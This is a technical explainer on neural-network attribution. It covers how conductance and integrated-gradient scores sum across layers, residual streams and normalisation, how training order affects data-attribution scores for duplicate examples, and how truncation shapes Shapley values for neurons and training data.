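The path in this formula is usually curved, because activations don't change in proportion to the input. One could instead go straight from the layer's baseline activations to its actual activations, and the scores would have the same sum. The 2019 version of *How Important Is a Neuron?* compares the two paths for $y_1 = x_1^2$, $y_2 = x_2$ and an output of $\sqrt{y_1}\,y_2$, which equals $x_1x_2$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the scores are:

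| Units and path | First | Second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input features, integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neurons, conductance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neurons, straight path | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

(The paper gives $y_1$ two thirds on the straight path because it drops a factor of one half.)

The paper's partition consistency condition requires $x_1$ and $y_1$ to have the same score, since $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$. Conductance meets this condition. The straight path doesn't, but the coordinate-consistency axiom proposed at Apollo Research requires that path, so no path can satisfy both conditions in this layer.

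Completeness guarantees sensitivity (a) on monotone paths, as Lundstrom and colleagues note, but a path on which a neuron rises and falls can violate it. Suppose one input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the neurons compute $y_1 = x$ and $y_2 = 4x(1-x)$, and the output is $y_1 - \frac32 y_1y_2$. The output rises from 0 to 1. Neuron 2 is at 0 at both ends, so only neuron 1 differs from its baseline value. Yet the conductances are

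$$\int_0^1 \big(1 - 6x(1-x)\big)dx = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 -\tfrac32 x\,(4 - 8x)\,dx = 1.$$

Neuron 2 gets all the credit, although setting it to its baseline value would change nothing.

### Adding up several layers

Conductance is complete for one layer at a time. In the saturation example, $y$ and $z$ are in successive layers and each has a conductance of 1, so their conductances sum to 2 even though the output is 1. Across $L$ successive layers, the scores sum to $L$ times the difference in output.

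*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) uses a general form of this rule, scoring the connections in a causal graph instead of its nodes. A *cut* separates the graph's sources from its output, and the scores of the connections that cross any one cut must sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. Successive layers of a network correspond to successive cuts, so adding the scores from two layers counts the same credit twice.

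This affects how people can report the scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues studied Inception, an image classifier, and scored 5,484 filters in nine successive layers, so all the scores together sum to nine times the difference. They suggest using conductance for explanations such as "half of the prediction was because of shape, and about 20% because of glare". These percentages make sense if the filters are in the same layer. If a glare filter feeds a shape filter in a later layer, the two shares overlap. (Neuron Shapley avoids the problem by treating filters from all layers as players in one game.)

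### Skip connections

In a transformer, the residual stream continues around each attention or MLP block, so the heads of one layer don't form a cut.

Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at the input $x$. A head in layer 1 adds $x$, which makes it $2x$, and a head in layer 2 adds half of what it reads, which makes it $3x$. For an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is 3:

| Unit | Conductance | Direct contribution |
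|---|---|---|
| Embedding (the starting value) | 3 | 1 |
| Head in layer 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Head in layer 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 5.5 | 3 |

The first head adds 1 to the output directly and another 0.5 through the second head. The remaining 1.5 comes from the part of the stream that goes around the first head. In layer 2, the head contributes 1 and the stream around it contributes 2. Scoring this bypass as an extra unit makes either layer complete.

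*Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) raises the same problem and also objects to scaling one head's attention up from zero while the other heads stay on, because each head then has a different baseline output. If either of two heads is enough to produce an output of 1, scaling one head changes nothing and the scores sum to 0. If the output needs both heads, each gets a score of 1 and the scores sum to 2. Scaling both heads together, with the output linear in each, gives each head a score of one half in both cases. The paper proposes a model whose output depends only on what passes through attention, which doesn't help anyone who wants to analyse an existing transformer.

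### Baselines that don't match between layers

Two layers can also have different totals because their baselines come from different states of the network. Researchers often use each layer's average activation as its baseline. Suppose a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and $x$ is $-1$ or $1$ equally often. The average input is 0, which gives an output of 0, but the average output is 0.5. For the input 1, the total is $1 - 0 = 1$ if the baseline is the average input and $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ if it is the average activation of the next layer. The Apollo researchers noted this inconsistency and added that a baseline of zero in every layer can fail in the same way, since a sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5.

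Conductance avoids the mismatch by running the network on one baseline input and using the activations that result in every layer. The user still has to find a neutral input. In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) applied neuron integrated gradients to a transformer that judges whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They wanted a baseline on which the model gave "relevant" and "non-relevant" the same probability, and tried several on 1,000 examples. On the original inputs, the average difference between the two probabilities was 1. Replacing every word with a padding symbol reduced it to 0.21, while using a zero vector instead reduced it only to 0.67. Replacing just the query left it at 1. They chose padding, so their scores account for the change from a baseline on which the model still favours one answer. This matters less for their purpose, which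 was to rank neurons and test the ranking by pruning.

### Direct contributions and the final normalisation

The direct contributions to a word's logit count each component of a transformer once. They leave nothing out because the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all attention and MLP blocks, as *ACE* (2025) derives. An attention block's output is in turn the sum of its heads' outputs, apart from a constant. However, a component gets no credit for its effects through later components. In the table above, the 0.5 that the first head contributes through the second counts towards the second.

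The contributions sum to the logit only if one holds the scale $\sigma$ of the final normalisation fixed. Removing a component changes $\sigma$, so the scores can differ from the effects of removal. For example, suppose the normalisation divides a vector by its length and the logit is the first coordinate of the result. If one component writes $(3, 0)$ and another writes $(0, 4)$, the stream has length 5 and the logit is $3/5 = 0.6$.

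| | Score with $\sigma$ fixed | Effect of the component on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Writes $(3,0)$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Writes $(0,4)$ | 0 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Removing the second component raises the logit to $3/3 = 1$. That component writes nothing in the logit's direction, but it makes the stream vector longer, and dividing by that length shrinks the first component's contribution.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that, for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, scores with a fixed scale differed from the direct effects of removal by 49% of the average effect size. They then replaced the normalisation layers one at a time with linear ones, fine-tuning the model as they went. The error fell to zero, as it must in a linear readout, but the scores are exact only for the modified model, whose loss on its fine-tuning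 data was about 0.07 higher than that of a model fine-tuned with normalisation.

They also examined three neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 medium that resemble the second component in the example. Each neuron shifts all the logits by about the same amount, which barely affects the probabilities. But replacing its activation with its mean value raised the loss in the original model, and had no effect in the version without normalisation. A table of direct contributions would miss these neurons' main role.

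*IG-Lens* (2026) keeps the normalisation inside the function it analyses. Let $f(h)$ be the probability of a chosen word if the model applied its final normalisation and output weights to the vector $h$. A layer's score is the integral of the gradient of $f$ along the straight line from the stream before the layer to the stream after it. This equals $f$ after the layer minus $f$ before it, so the intermediate values cancel and the scores sum to $f(h_n) - f(h_{\text{base}})$, where $h_n$ is the final vector and $h_{\text{base}}$ is the average over the text's positions. The last layer's score is exactly the direct effect of removing that layer. An earlier layer's score is the difference between two predictions that the model never makes, because the model applies $f$ only at the end.

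Gated MLPs need a correction too, because they multiply two activations. For a product $uv$, activation times gradient gives $uv$ to each factor, which doubles the total. Arora and colleagues show that RelP is complete if it halves the gradient at each such product and treats the normalisation scale as a constant. Without the halving, a path through three gated MLPs would be counted eight times.

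### Completeness and ablation

Complete scores need not predict ablation better than incomplete ones. For 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues took the ten filters that each method scored highest, switched them off one at a time and recorded how much the score of the predicted class fell. They ran a similar test on a text classifier for sentiment. The correlations with ablation were:

| Score | Images | Text |
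|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Average gradient along the path | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Conductance is the only complete method in the table, yet activation times gradient outperformed it in both tests. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this result an artefact, because switching off one filter at a time is much like computing a discrete gradient.

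Small examples only partly support this. If the output is $y_1y_2$ and both neurons are at 1, removing either lowers the output by 1. Activation times gradient also gives each neuron 1, while conductance gives each neuron 1/2 if they rise together from 0. In the saturation example, however, removing $y$ lowers the output by 1, which matches the conductance, while activation times gradient gives 0. The high correlations suggest that the chosen filters were rarely saturated. As with TracIn, a correlation can't show whether the total is right.

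The 2019 version of the paper leaves this test out of its main text and relies on another test of the ranking, in which the researchers trained a simple classifier on only the highest-scoring filters. Over four sets of five image classes, five filters chosen by conductance gave an accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 56.9% for activation times gradient. With 20 filters, the accuracies were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%.

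Shrikumar and colleagues tested the sizes of the scores in a classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from those on a black image, reset them to their black-image activations, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. Completeness guarantees that the two match only when the whole layer is reset. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for neuron integrated gradients, which is complete, and 255.3 for the gradient times the difference in activation, which is not. DeepLIFT, which is also complete, had an error of 145.7. So whether a method was complete for the whole layer indicated little about how well its scores predicted the effect of resetting part of it.

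### Whether internal units need a total

When the Apollo researchers argued for integrated gradients in 2024, one critic tentatively rejected the completeness axiom. The critic doubted that any sensible method could satisfy it, for networks or for attribution in general, and saw no reason to care about the slope at the baseline. A defender, also tentative, replied that completeness normalises the scores, and that scores without any such bound are hardly attributions.

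Redundancy supports the critic. If two heads are interchangeable, a complete method that treats them equally gives each one half of their joint effect, as it does with duplicated training examples. Yet no removal has half the effect, since removing one head changes nothing and removing both eliminates the whole effect. The heads' individual ablation scores, 0 and 0, can't serve as shares either, because they don't add up to the joint effect.

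Forcing the scores to sum to 1 makes them look like shares but does not settle what the total should be. *LIG* (2026) normalises the scores of each layer's heads this way so that percentages can be followed from module to module. But a layer whose heads barely change the output then gets the same total as a layer whose heads determine it.

The Apollo researchers also had a practical reason for using integrated gradients. They estimated that measuring how each of $d$ features in one layer affects each of $d$ features in the next takes about $d^2$ runs with ablation, but a number of backward passes proportional to $d$ with integrated gradients. This would save compute even if the scores didn't need to sum to a particular total. A ranking checked by ablation is enough to find the components worth studying. But claiming that a head supplies 20% of a logit requires scores that sum to that logit,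 with the embedding and every other component included.

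## Deciding whether equal examples must get equal scores

Completeness fixes the sum of all the scores, but not how two identical training examples should split their share of it. Symmetry seems to require equal scores, yet Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage of TracIn that copies can get different ones. The disagreement arises because stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, processes examples in sequence, so when it reaches a later copy, the model has already learned from the first.

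### Two copies in one training run

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ that starts at 0. The loss on an example with target $y$ is $\frac12(w-y)^2$ and the step size is 0.5, so each step moves the weight halfway to the target. The model trains on A (target 1), then on B (target 0), then on A′, an exact copy of A. The weight moves to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625.

We can score each training example by how much the loss on a test example with target 1 falls at that training example's step, which is the idea behind TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley. Or we can skip that step, run the others in the same order, and score the example by how much this raises the final test loss.

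| Example | Weight before and after | Fall in loss at its own step | Rise in final loss if we skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 → 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.055 |
| B | 0.5 → 0.25 | −0.156 | −0.039 |
| A′ | 0.25 → 0.625 | 0.211 | 0.211 |

The two copies get different scores in both columns, with A higher in one and A′ higher in the other. Training uses A first, when the model is untrained and there is more error to remove. But each later step halves A's effect on the weight, and the model would have learned the same thing from A′ without A. A′ has the same score in both columns because no step comes after it.

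The order also changes the trained model. If B comes first, the weight ends at 0.75, and if B comes last, it ends at 0.375. In general, the second of two steps uses a gradient that the first step has already changed. Let $g_A$, $g_B$ be the gradients of the two losses at the starting point, $H_A$, $H_B$ their Hessians and $\eta$ the step size. Training on A and then B gives

$$\theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B(\theta - \eta g_A) \approx \theta - \eta g_A - \eta g_B + \eta^2 H_B\, g_A .$$

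Reversing the order replaces the last term with $\eta^2 H_A\, g_B$, so the results differ by about $\eta^2(H_B g_A - H_A g_B)$. In the example this is $0.25 \times (-1 - 0) = -0.25$, exactly the difference between the endpoints 0.25 and 0.5.

LeDoux (2026) remarks in *The Order Is The Message* that order is irrelevant to the final solution when the loss is convex. That is true only if training converges. The example has a convex loss, but with the step size fixed at 0.5, order still matters however many times the three steps are repeated. The weight at the end of each pass settles at 5/7, or at 2/3 if A is left out of every pass and 1/3 if A′ is. If the step size instead shrinks slowly towards zero, the weight settles at 2/3 in any order, and leaving out either copy gives 1/2.

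### What the symmetry axiom requires

The axiom applies to two examples only if both would add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither. This condition does not depend directly on whether the examples have the same content, so whether the axiom applies to two copies depends on the utility function.

Suppose $v(S)$ is the fall in test loss when training runs only the steps in $S$, in their original order. Then $v(\{A, B\}) = 0.219$, because B comes last and undoes part of the learning, while $v(\{B, A'\}) = 0.375$. Because replacing A with its copy A′ changes $v$, the symmetry axiom doesn't require them to get equal scores. The Shapley value, which satisfies symmetry in every game, gives A 0.195, A′ 0.273 and B −0.039 here.

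Subtracting one Shapley formula from the other shows where the gap comes from:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\big].$$

The weights sum to 1, so the gap is a weighted average of how much the utility changes when the two examples are swapped. In the example, the swap changes nothing when added to the empty coalition and changes the utility by −0.156 when B is present. The average is −0.078, which is $0.195 - 0.273$. The formula also covers near-copies, because if swapping two examples never changes the utility by more than some amount, their Shapley values can't differ by more than that amount.

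Now let $v(S)$ be the average fall in test loss over all orders of the examples in $S$. Either copy together with B has a utility of 0.297, the copies are interchangeable, and the symmetry axiom applies again. Both copies get a Shapley value of 0.225 and a leave-one-out effect of 0.104. A method meant to estimate these values violates symmetry if it returns 0.375 for A and 0.211 for A′.

### Removing an example from one step

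*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* argues for scores that belong to one training run. It uses the *trajectory-specific leave-one-out* effect, which Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019 under the name SGD-influence. Let $\theta_T$ be the final parameters, and let $\theta'_T$ be the final parameters of a run that leaves example $z$ out of step $s$ but otherwise uses the same starting point and the same batches. For a test example $z'$, the effect is

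$$\ell(\theta'_T, z') - \ell(\theta_T, z').$$

This is what the last column of the table contains. Computing it exactly takes a new run from step $s$ onwards for every example, so researchers use a first-order estimate:

$$\eta_s\,\nabla\ell(\theta_T, z')^\top \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_k H_k)\right]\nabla\ell(\theta_s, z).$$

The gradient on the right, times the step size, is the change in the parameters that the example caused at step $s$. Each factor in the product is the effect of one later step on that change, and $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The test gradient converts the remaining parameter change into a change in loss. In the three-step example, every factor is one half, and the estimates are 0.047 for A and 0.141 for A′. The ranking is right, but the score for A′ is a third too low. The estimated change in the weight is exact here, so the whole error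 comes from treating the test loss as linear in the weight.

With a standard approximation to the Hessian, the estimate becomes the example's own contribution minus a correction for each later example. Each correction is larger when the two examples' gradients are more similar, and an exact copy is the extreme case. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence* describes an early document about quantum computing, which loses influence if the model is later trained on many others on that subject.

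To check the estimates, the researchers removed 100 handwritten digits one at a time and retrained with the same batch order. On a small convolutional network, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.82 when they removed a digit from the last epoch only, and 0.68 when they removed it from all ten epochs. On a fully connected network, estimates from influence functions had almost no correlation with the actual effects. Influence functions also give the same estimate for both kinds of removal, since they use only the final model.

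The paper explains this by deriving the influence function as an average. If the parameters and the Hessian stay the same throughout training, and the example is equally likely to enter at any step, then averaging the estimate over all steps gives approximately the influence function. This averaging removes the effect of timing, so copies get equal scores, but real training runs rarely meet the assumptions behind it.

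The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, while most large models train with AdamW. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW and compared both formulas with actual removals from AdamW runs. The table shows rank correlations for some of their settings:

| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
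| Fully connected, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected, digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Even the AdamW formula works poorly at high learning rates. It also becomes less accurate as more training steps follow the example, because each step adds an error. In the digit experiments, most of this error came from the estimated change in the parameters, which was exact in the three-step example. An early copy's score is therefore usually less reliable than a late copy's, and a difference between them may come partly from errors in the estimate.

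### Early and late examples

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence* also used the estimates to measure when in training an example matters most. For Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, an example's influence on the final model, divided by the learning rate, had three phases. It was very high for a short time at the start, dropped for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. The explanation is that early gradients are so large that a substantial part of their effect survives. After that, gradients are similar in size, so an example's influence depends mainly on how many later examples overwrite it.

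The researchers tested this by choosing training batches carefully in some phases and at random in others. Selecting carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout, and cut the extra compute for selection by more than a factor of five.

A different training text can also have more influence on a test example than an exact copy of it. In GPT-2 trained for three epochs, the test example was a passage about a military video game that was also in the training data. After the first epoch, the training text with the most influence on it was about war history, because the model had been trained on the passage during the low-influence stretch. After the second and third epochs, the most influential text was the passage itself.

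The three phases aren't universal. When the researchers continued training an already pretrained GPT-2 on the Pile, the final rise disappeared. They also applied the plain formula to AdamW runs, the mismatch that Deng and colleagues found so damaging. The batch-selection experiment is better evidence for the phases than the scores are, since it measured the loss of trained models directly.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) uses a different score, which peaks elsewhere. The score is the amount by which each update reduces the squared distance between the current and final parameters. These reductions sum to the squared distance between the start and end of training, so the score has its own completeness property. In the three-step example, A scores 0.375, B scores −0.125 and A′ scores 0.141, so A is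 again the highest.

In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Near the end, about 8–10% of examples moved the model away from its final parameters, compared with at most about 1% for most of the first 70,000 steps. These results are compatible with the three phases. An update in the middle of training can move the model much closer to its final parameters and still be replaceable, because later examples would have moved it there too.

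Part of the timing effect seems to depend on the stage of training rather than on a particular data order. Nishida and colleagues found that literature aligned better with the path to the final parameters early in training, and scientific and technical text aligned better later. The pattern was broadly similar across 18 models, including some that differed only in data order.

### Averaging over training runs

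Averaging the trajectory-specific effect over random starting points and training orders gives an expected leave-one-out effect. If all orders are equally likely, two copies of an example get equal scores, because removing either one leaves the same data set.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, go further and compare whole distributions. Training on a data set $D$ gives a random model, so a measurement $m$, such as the loss on a test example, has a distribution $m_\#\mu_D$. The influence of example $z$ is

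$$\Delta\big(m_\#\mu_D \,\|\, m_\#\mu_{D \setminus z}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ can be the difference in means, the difference in variances or the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other). Copies get equal scores for every choice of $\Delta$, by the same argument as for the mean.

The choice still affects how examples compare with one another. In the three-step example, the final weight is 0.75, 0.625 or 0.375, depending on where B falls in the order. Without B it is always 0.75, so B accounts for all the variation between orders. Mlodozeniec and colleagues similarly found that, in a small regression task, removing one point changed the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the prediction much less certain.

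They also reinterpret the poor match between influence functions and retraining. In a large data set, removing one example changes the distribution so little that random variation between runs hides the change. If the change in the mean is a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, about 80,000 independent runs with the example and 80,000 without it are necessary before the difference is twice its standard error. (Such noise is also an argument for weighting coalitions differently from the Shapley value.)

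Their main theorem is that, as training continues, the trajectory-specific estimate converges to the influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat. The theorem requires step sizes to shrink at a suitable rate and the model to converge to a local minimum. On a concrete-strength data set, the correlation between the two reached about 90% late in training. So within a single long run, copies of an example can end up with nearly equal scores. Large language models often train on each text only once, which leaves them far from this limit.

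Two examples can have the same average effect but differ in ways that matter. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) compares an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points with one whose removal raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs. Someone who retrains once should remove the first, while someone who trains many models and keeps the best gains more from removing the second.

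Panda and colleagues define an example's *f-influence* by how well a statistical test could tell from the result of training whether the example had been included. It is a curve that gives the lowest possible rate of missed removals for each rate of false alarms. If two examples' curves cross, neither example is more influential overall. Panda and colleagues argue that training consists of so many similar steps that the curve approaches the one for telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means $\mu$ apart. Examples can then be ranked by $\mu$. With $\mu = 0.5$, the best test with a 5% false alarm rate misses 87% of removals, and with $\mu = 3$ it misses 9%.

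Estimating $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the algorithm uses just one. At each epoch, it compares the test gradient with the gradients of two batches, one that includes the example and one that doesn't. It treats the results from different epochs as samples from the two distributions, using variation within a run in place of variation between runs.

To test how much timing matters, researchers trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the first two images of the digit 1. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK gave the first image a high score when the network saw it early and a much lower one when it came later. The new method's scores were much more consistent across runs. Influence functions give copies equal scores within one run, but their scores can change between runs because a different order produces a different final model, with different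 gradients.

A consistent ranking can still be inaccurate, since a ranking fixed in advance would be perfectly consistent. Panda and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment in which they hid 50 biased texts about Joe Biden in the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B. Their method placed over 60% of these texts in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, a variant of TracIn that averages over checkpoints.

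### How much order changes a trained model

The choice between these scores would matter less if order hardly affected the trained model. Recent measurements of this effect vary widely. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.005 from batch order over 20 runs. Changing the held-out data gave 0.012, but over only three runs.

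*The FID Lottery* (2026) found a larger share in image generators. It measured how much FID, a score for how closely generated images resemble real ones, varied between runs. Varying only the data order reproduced 51% of the full standard deviation, compared with 67% for the starting weights and 77% for the random noise used in training. These shares overlap, so they don't sum to 100%. Most runs that differed only in data order had nearly identical scores, but a few were much worse. This looks more like the example that matters in one run out of ten than like the bell curves of f-influence, although the study varied the order and didn't remove examples.

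An unchanged average can also hide different behaviour. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) reports that a digit classifier retrained on the same data in a different order relied on different parts of the image to tell 2 from 7, and mistook more 7s for 2s. Two runs are too few to show how common such changes are.

LeDoux reports the most extreme result. He trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible inputs. When the examples came in the same order every epoch, two of the orders, one of them random, led to 99.5% test accuracy within 659 epochs. With reshuffling, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. Another order prevented learning altogether. LeDoux argues that the second-order terms from the formula for swapped steps add up when the order repeats and largely cancel when it changes. This is one author's work on a single artificial task, and it provides little evidence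 about ordinary shuffled training, but it shows that order can determine whether a network learns a task at all.

### When to require equal scores

Suppose two people sell the same document, as A and A′, to a developer who shuffles the data and trains once. Paying by the fall in loss at each step gives the owner of A almost twice as much as the owner of A′, while paying by the effect of skipping a step gives the owner of A′ nearly four times as much as the owner of A. Because neither owner did anything to earn the difference, payment should satisfy symmetry, using a utility averaged over the orders the shuffle could have produced.

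*Capturing the Temporal Dependence* objects that the people involved care about the model in use, not an average over models that nobody deployed. That is a reason to base the total payment on the actual run, but not to pay the owners of identical documents differently because of the shuffle. A compromise that addresses both concerns and takes less computation is to score the actual run and split the copies' combined score equally. With the fixed-order Shapley values of 0.195 and 0.273, each owner gets 0.234, and the scores still sum to the improvement in the deployed model.

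If the developer chose the training order on purpose, for example by saving the best documents for the end, averaging over all orders would describe a training procedure that nobody used. The average should include only orders that the actual procedure can produce. Two copies of a document are no longer interchangeable if the procedure always places them in different stages. Whether their owners should still get equal pay depends on the contract.

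Equal scores would hide the information a developer needs to diagnose a single run. To learn why the test loss jumped when it did, the developer needs the change at each step, where a copy that did harm must score differently from one that did not. To learn what the final model still depends on, the developer needs the trajectory-specific effect. To delete a document completely, the developer has to remove every copy in the same run. Skipping A and A′ together raises the final loss by 0.430, while their separate effects sum to 0.266.

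## Checking the coalitions that Shapley values average over

Averaging over training orders gives two copies of an example equal scores, but a Shapley value is also an average over coalitions. Most of these coalitions are training sets or networks that nobody would use.

### Every size gets the same weight

The Shapley formula gives each coalition of $k$ other units a weight of $k!\,(n-k-1)!/n!$. There are $\binom{n-1}{k}$ coalitions of that size, so their combined weight is

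$$\binom{n-1}{k}\cdot\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

Shapley values give each coalition size from 0 to $n-1$ equal total weight, because a unit is equally likely to arrive at any position in a random ordering. With 1,000 training examples, a tenth of the weight is on coalitions of fewer than 100 examples. Only a thousandth is on the coalition of all 999 others, which is the one leave-one-out uses.

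Shapley values weight all coalition sizes equally, but some sizes can contribute more credit than others. Let $u(k)$ be the average utility of a random coalition of size $k$. In a random order, the unit in place $k+1$ gets the change in utility when it joins, so coalitions of size $k$ add $u(k+1) - u(k)$ to the sum of all scores. A plot of $u(k)$ therefore shows which sizes the credit comes from, and a few random orders are enough to draw it. The curve for training data usually rises steeply at first and then levels off, while the curve for a trained network can stay flat until almost every unit is present.

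### Neuron Shapley on Inception-v3

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. A coalition is the set of filters left working. They mean-ablated the other filters, replacing each one's output with its average over a set of validation images. They did not change the weights, because even fine-tuning the network for each coalition would take too much computation. A coalition's utility is the network's accuracy on a random batch of 128 images.

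To estimate the scores, they start with the full network, remove filters one at a time in random order and record how much each removal lowers the accuracy. Averaging over many orders gives the Shapley values. Two shortcuts make this affordable:

- *Truncation*: once accuracy falls below a threshold, the network is "considered dead", and every filter still to come in that order gets a contribution of zero.
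- *Adaptive sampling*: the algorithm treats the search for the 100 best filters as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which slot machines are worth another try. It keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value and samples only those filters whose interval contains the current 100th-largest value. When no such filter remains, it stops.

Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet, a smaller network, to tell men's faces from women's. On this network, adaptive sampling needed about an eleventh as many samples as plain sampling and gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

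The Shapley scores identified a very small set of critical filters. Removing the top 10 from Inception-v3 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. When filters were ranked by conductance instead, about twice as many had to be removed to reduce accuracy to chance.

With other utilities, the same method found filters responsible for particular behaviours. When the utility was accuracy on photographs of carousels, removing the top 20 filters cut that accuracy to 8%, while removing the top 20 ranked by conductance cut it to 40%. On a set of faces balanced by gender and skin colour, removing the filters with the most negative scores raised SqueezeNet's accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%, and its accuracy on black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

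### Most of the weight is on dead networks

Ghorbani and Zou also removed filters in 100 random orders to see how soon the networks fail. Inception-v3 stopped working once about 10% of its filters were missing, and SqueezeNet once about 20% were. A filter is equally likely to come up at any point in the order, so about 90% of the weight in an Inception-v3 filter's Shapley value falls on networks that had already stopped working before that filter was removed. For SqueezeNet, the share is about 80%.

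If $\bar\Delta_i$ is the average drop in accuracy from removing filter $i$ while the network still works, its score is roughly

$$\phi_i \approx 0.1 \times \bar\Delta_i + 0.9 \times 0.$$

The factor of 0.1 is the same for every filter, so it doesn't affect the ranking. This helps explain why the scores identify critical filters so well even though most coalitions in the average contribute nothing. The scores measure what a filter does in a slightly damaged network, which is a reasonable thing to measure.

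The scores are harder to defend as shares of the network's accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou give the threshold for Inception-v3 as 20% in one appendix and 10% in another. If it is 20%, each order stops at some accuracy below 20%, and no filter is credited with the accuracy that remains. The scores then sum to between 54 and 74 percentage points instead of the full 74.

Without truncation, dead networks can also distort the ranking. SqueezeNet's test set is split 60 to 40 between the two genders, so a dead network scores 60% if it always gives the more common answer and 40% if it always gives the other. Ghorbani and Zou saw accuracy drop sharply from 60% to 40% as they removed filters. A filter whose removal causes this drop would get 20 points of credit, even though the drop has nothing to do with recognising faces. They set the truncation threshold for this network at 60%, which should keep most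 such drops out of the scores, so in this respect the truncated estimate is better than the exact Shapley value.

### Why the axioms don't prevent this

The Shapley axioms constrain how to divide a utility function, but they don't require its values to be meaningful. The uniqueness proof in *Neuron Shapley* puts no condition on the utility.

For example, suppose a classifier has three heads, A, B and C, and needs all of them. If any head is missing, it gives the same answer to every input, and the test set is again split 60 to 40:

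| Heads present | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, B alone or C alone | 0.4 |
| A alone, or any two | 0.6 |
| All three | 1.0 |

The Shapley values are 0.27 for A and 0.17 each for B and C. They sum to 0.6, the rise in accuracy from no heads to all three, and they satisfy every other axiom. But the classifier depends equally on all three heads, and removing any one of them lowers its accuracy by 0.4. A scores higher only because the network with A alone happens to predict the more common class. If every network missing at least one head predicted that class, each head would get 0.13.

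By linearity, any part of the utility that is non-zero only on broken networks adds its own Shapley values to the scores.

### Models trained on a handful of examples

Data Shapley adds training examples in random order and trains a new model after each one. Ghorbani and Zou set no minimum number of examples, so the difference in performance between models trained on two and three examples counts as much as the difference between models trained on 902 and 903. They truncate each order once the model's performance is so close to that of a model trained on the full data set that the difference could be noise in the test score. The remaining examples get zero for that order. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) gives the same justification for truncating, that an extra example adds less as the training set grows.

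Truncation therefore restricts Neuron Shapley to nearly complete networks, while Data Shapley keeps the small training subsets and can stop adding examples long before the set is complete. On synthetic data, stopping every order after the first quarter of the examples still gave scores with a rank correlation of around 0.8 with the untruncated ones.

In very small training sets, examples can get credit for things that hardly matter in a large one. Suppose a data set has 900 negative and 100 positive examples, and we test on equal numbers of each. A model that has seen only one class scores 50%, and its score jumps when we add the first example of the other class. If we add examples in random order, the first is negative nine times out of ten, so a positive example gets the credit for the jump. Each positive example thus gets $0.9/100$ of the jump on average and each negative example gets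 $0.1/900$, a ratio of 81 to 1. The model does need both classes, but removing any single example from the full training set still leaves plenty of each.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, calculated how much small coalitions matter in general. They assume that utility is a smooth function of the proportions in the pooled data. The effect of adding one data set to $k$ others is then about $c/k$, where $c$ depends on how the new data differ from the rest. Averaging over all sizes gives

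$$\phi \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{c}{k} \approx c\,\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

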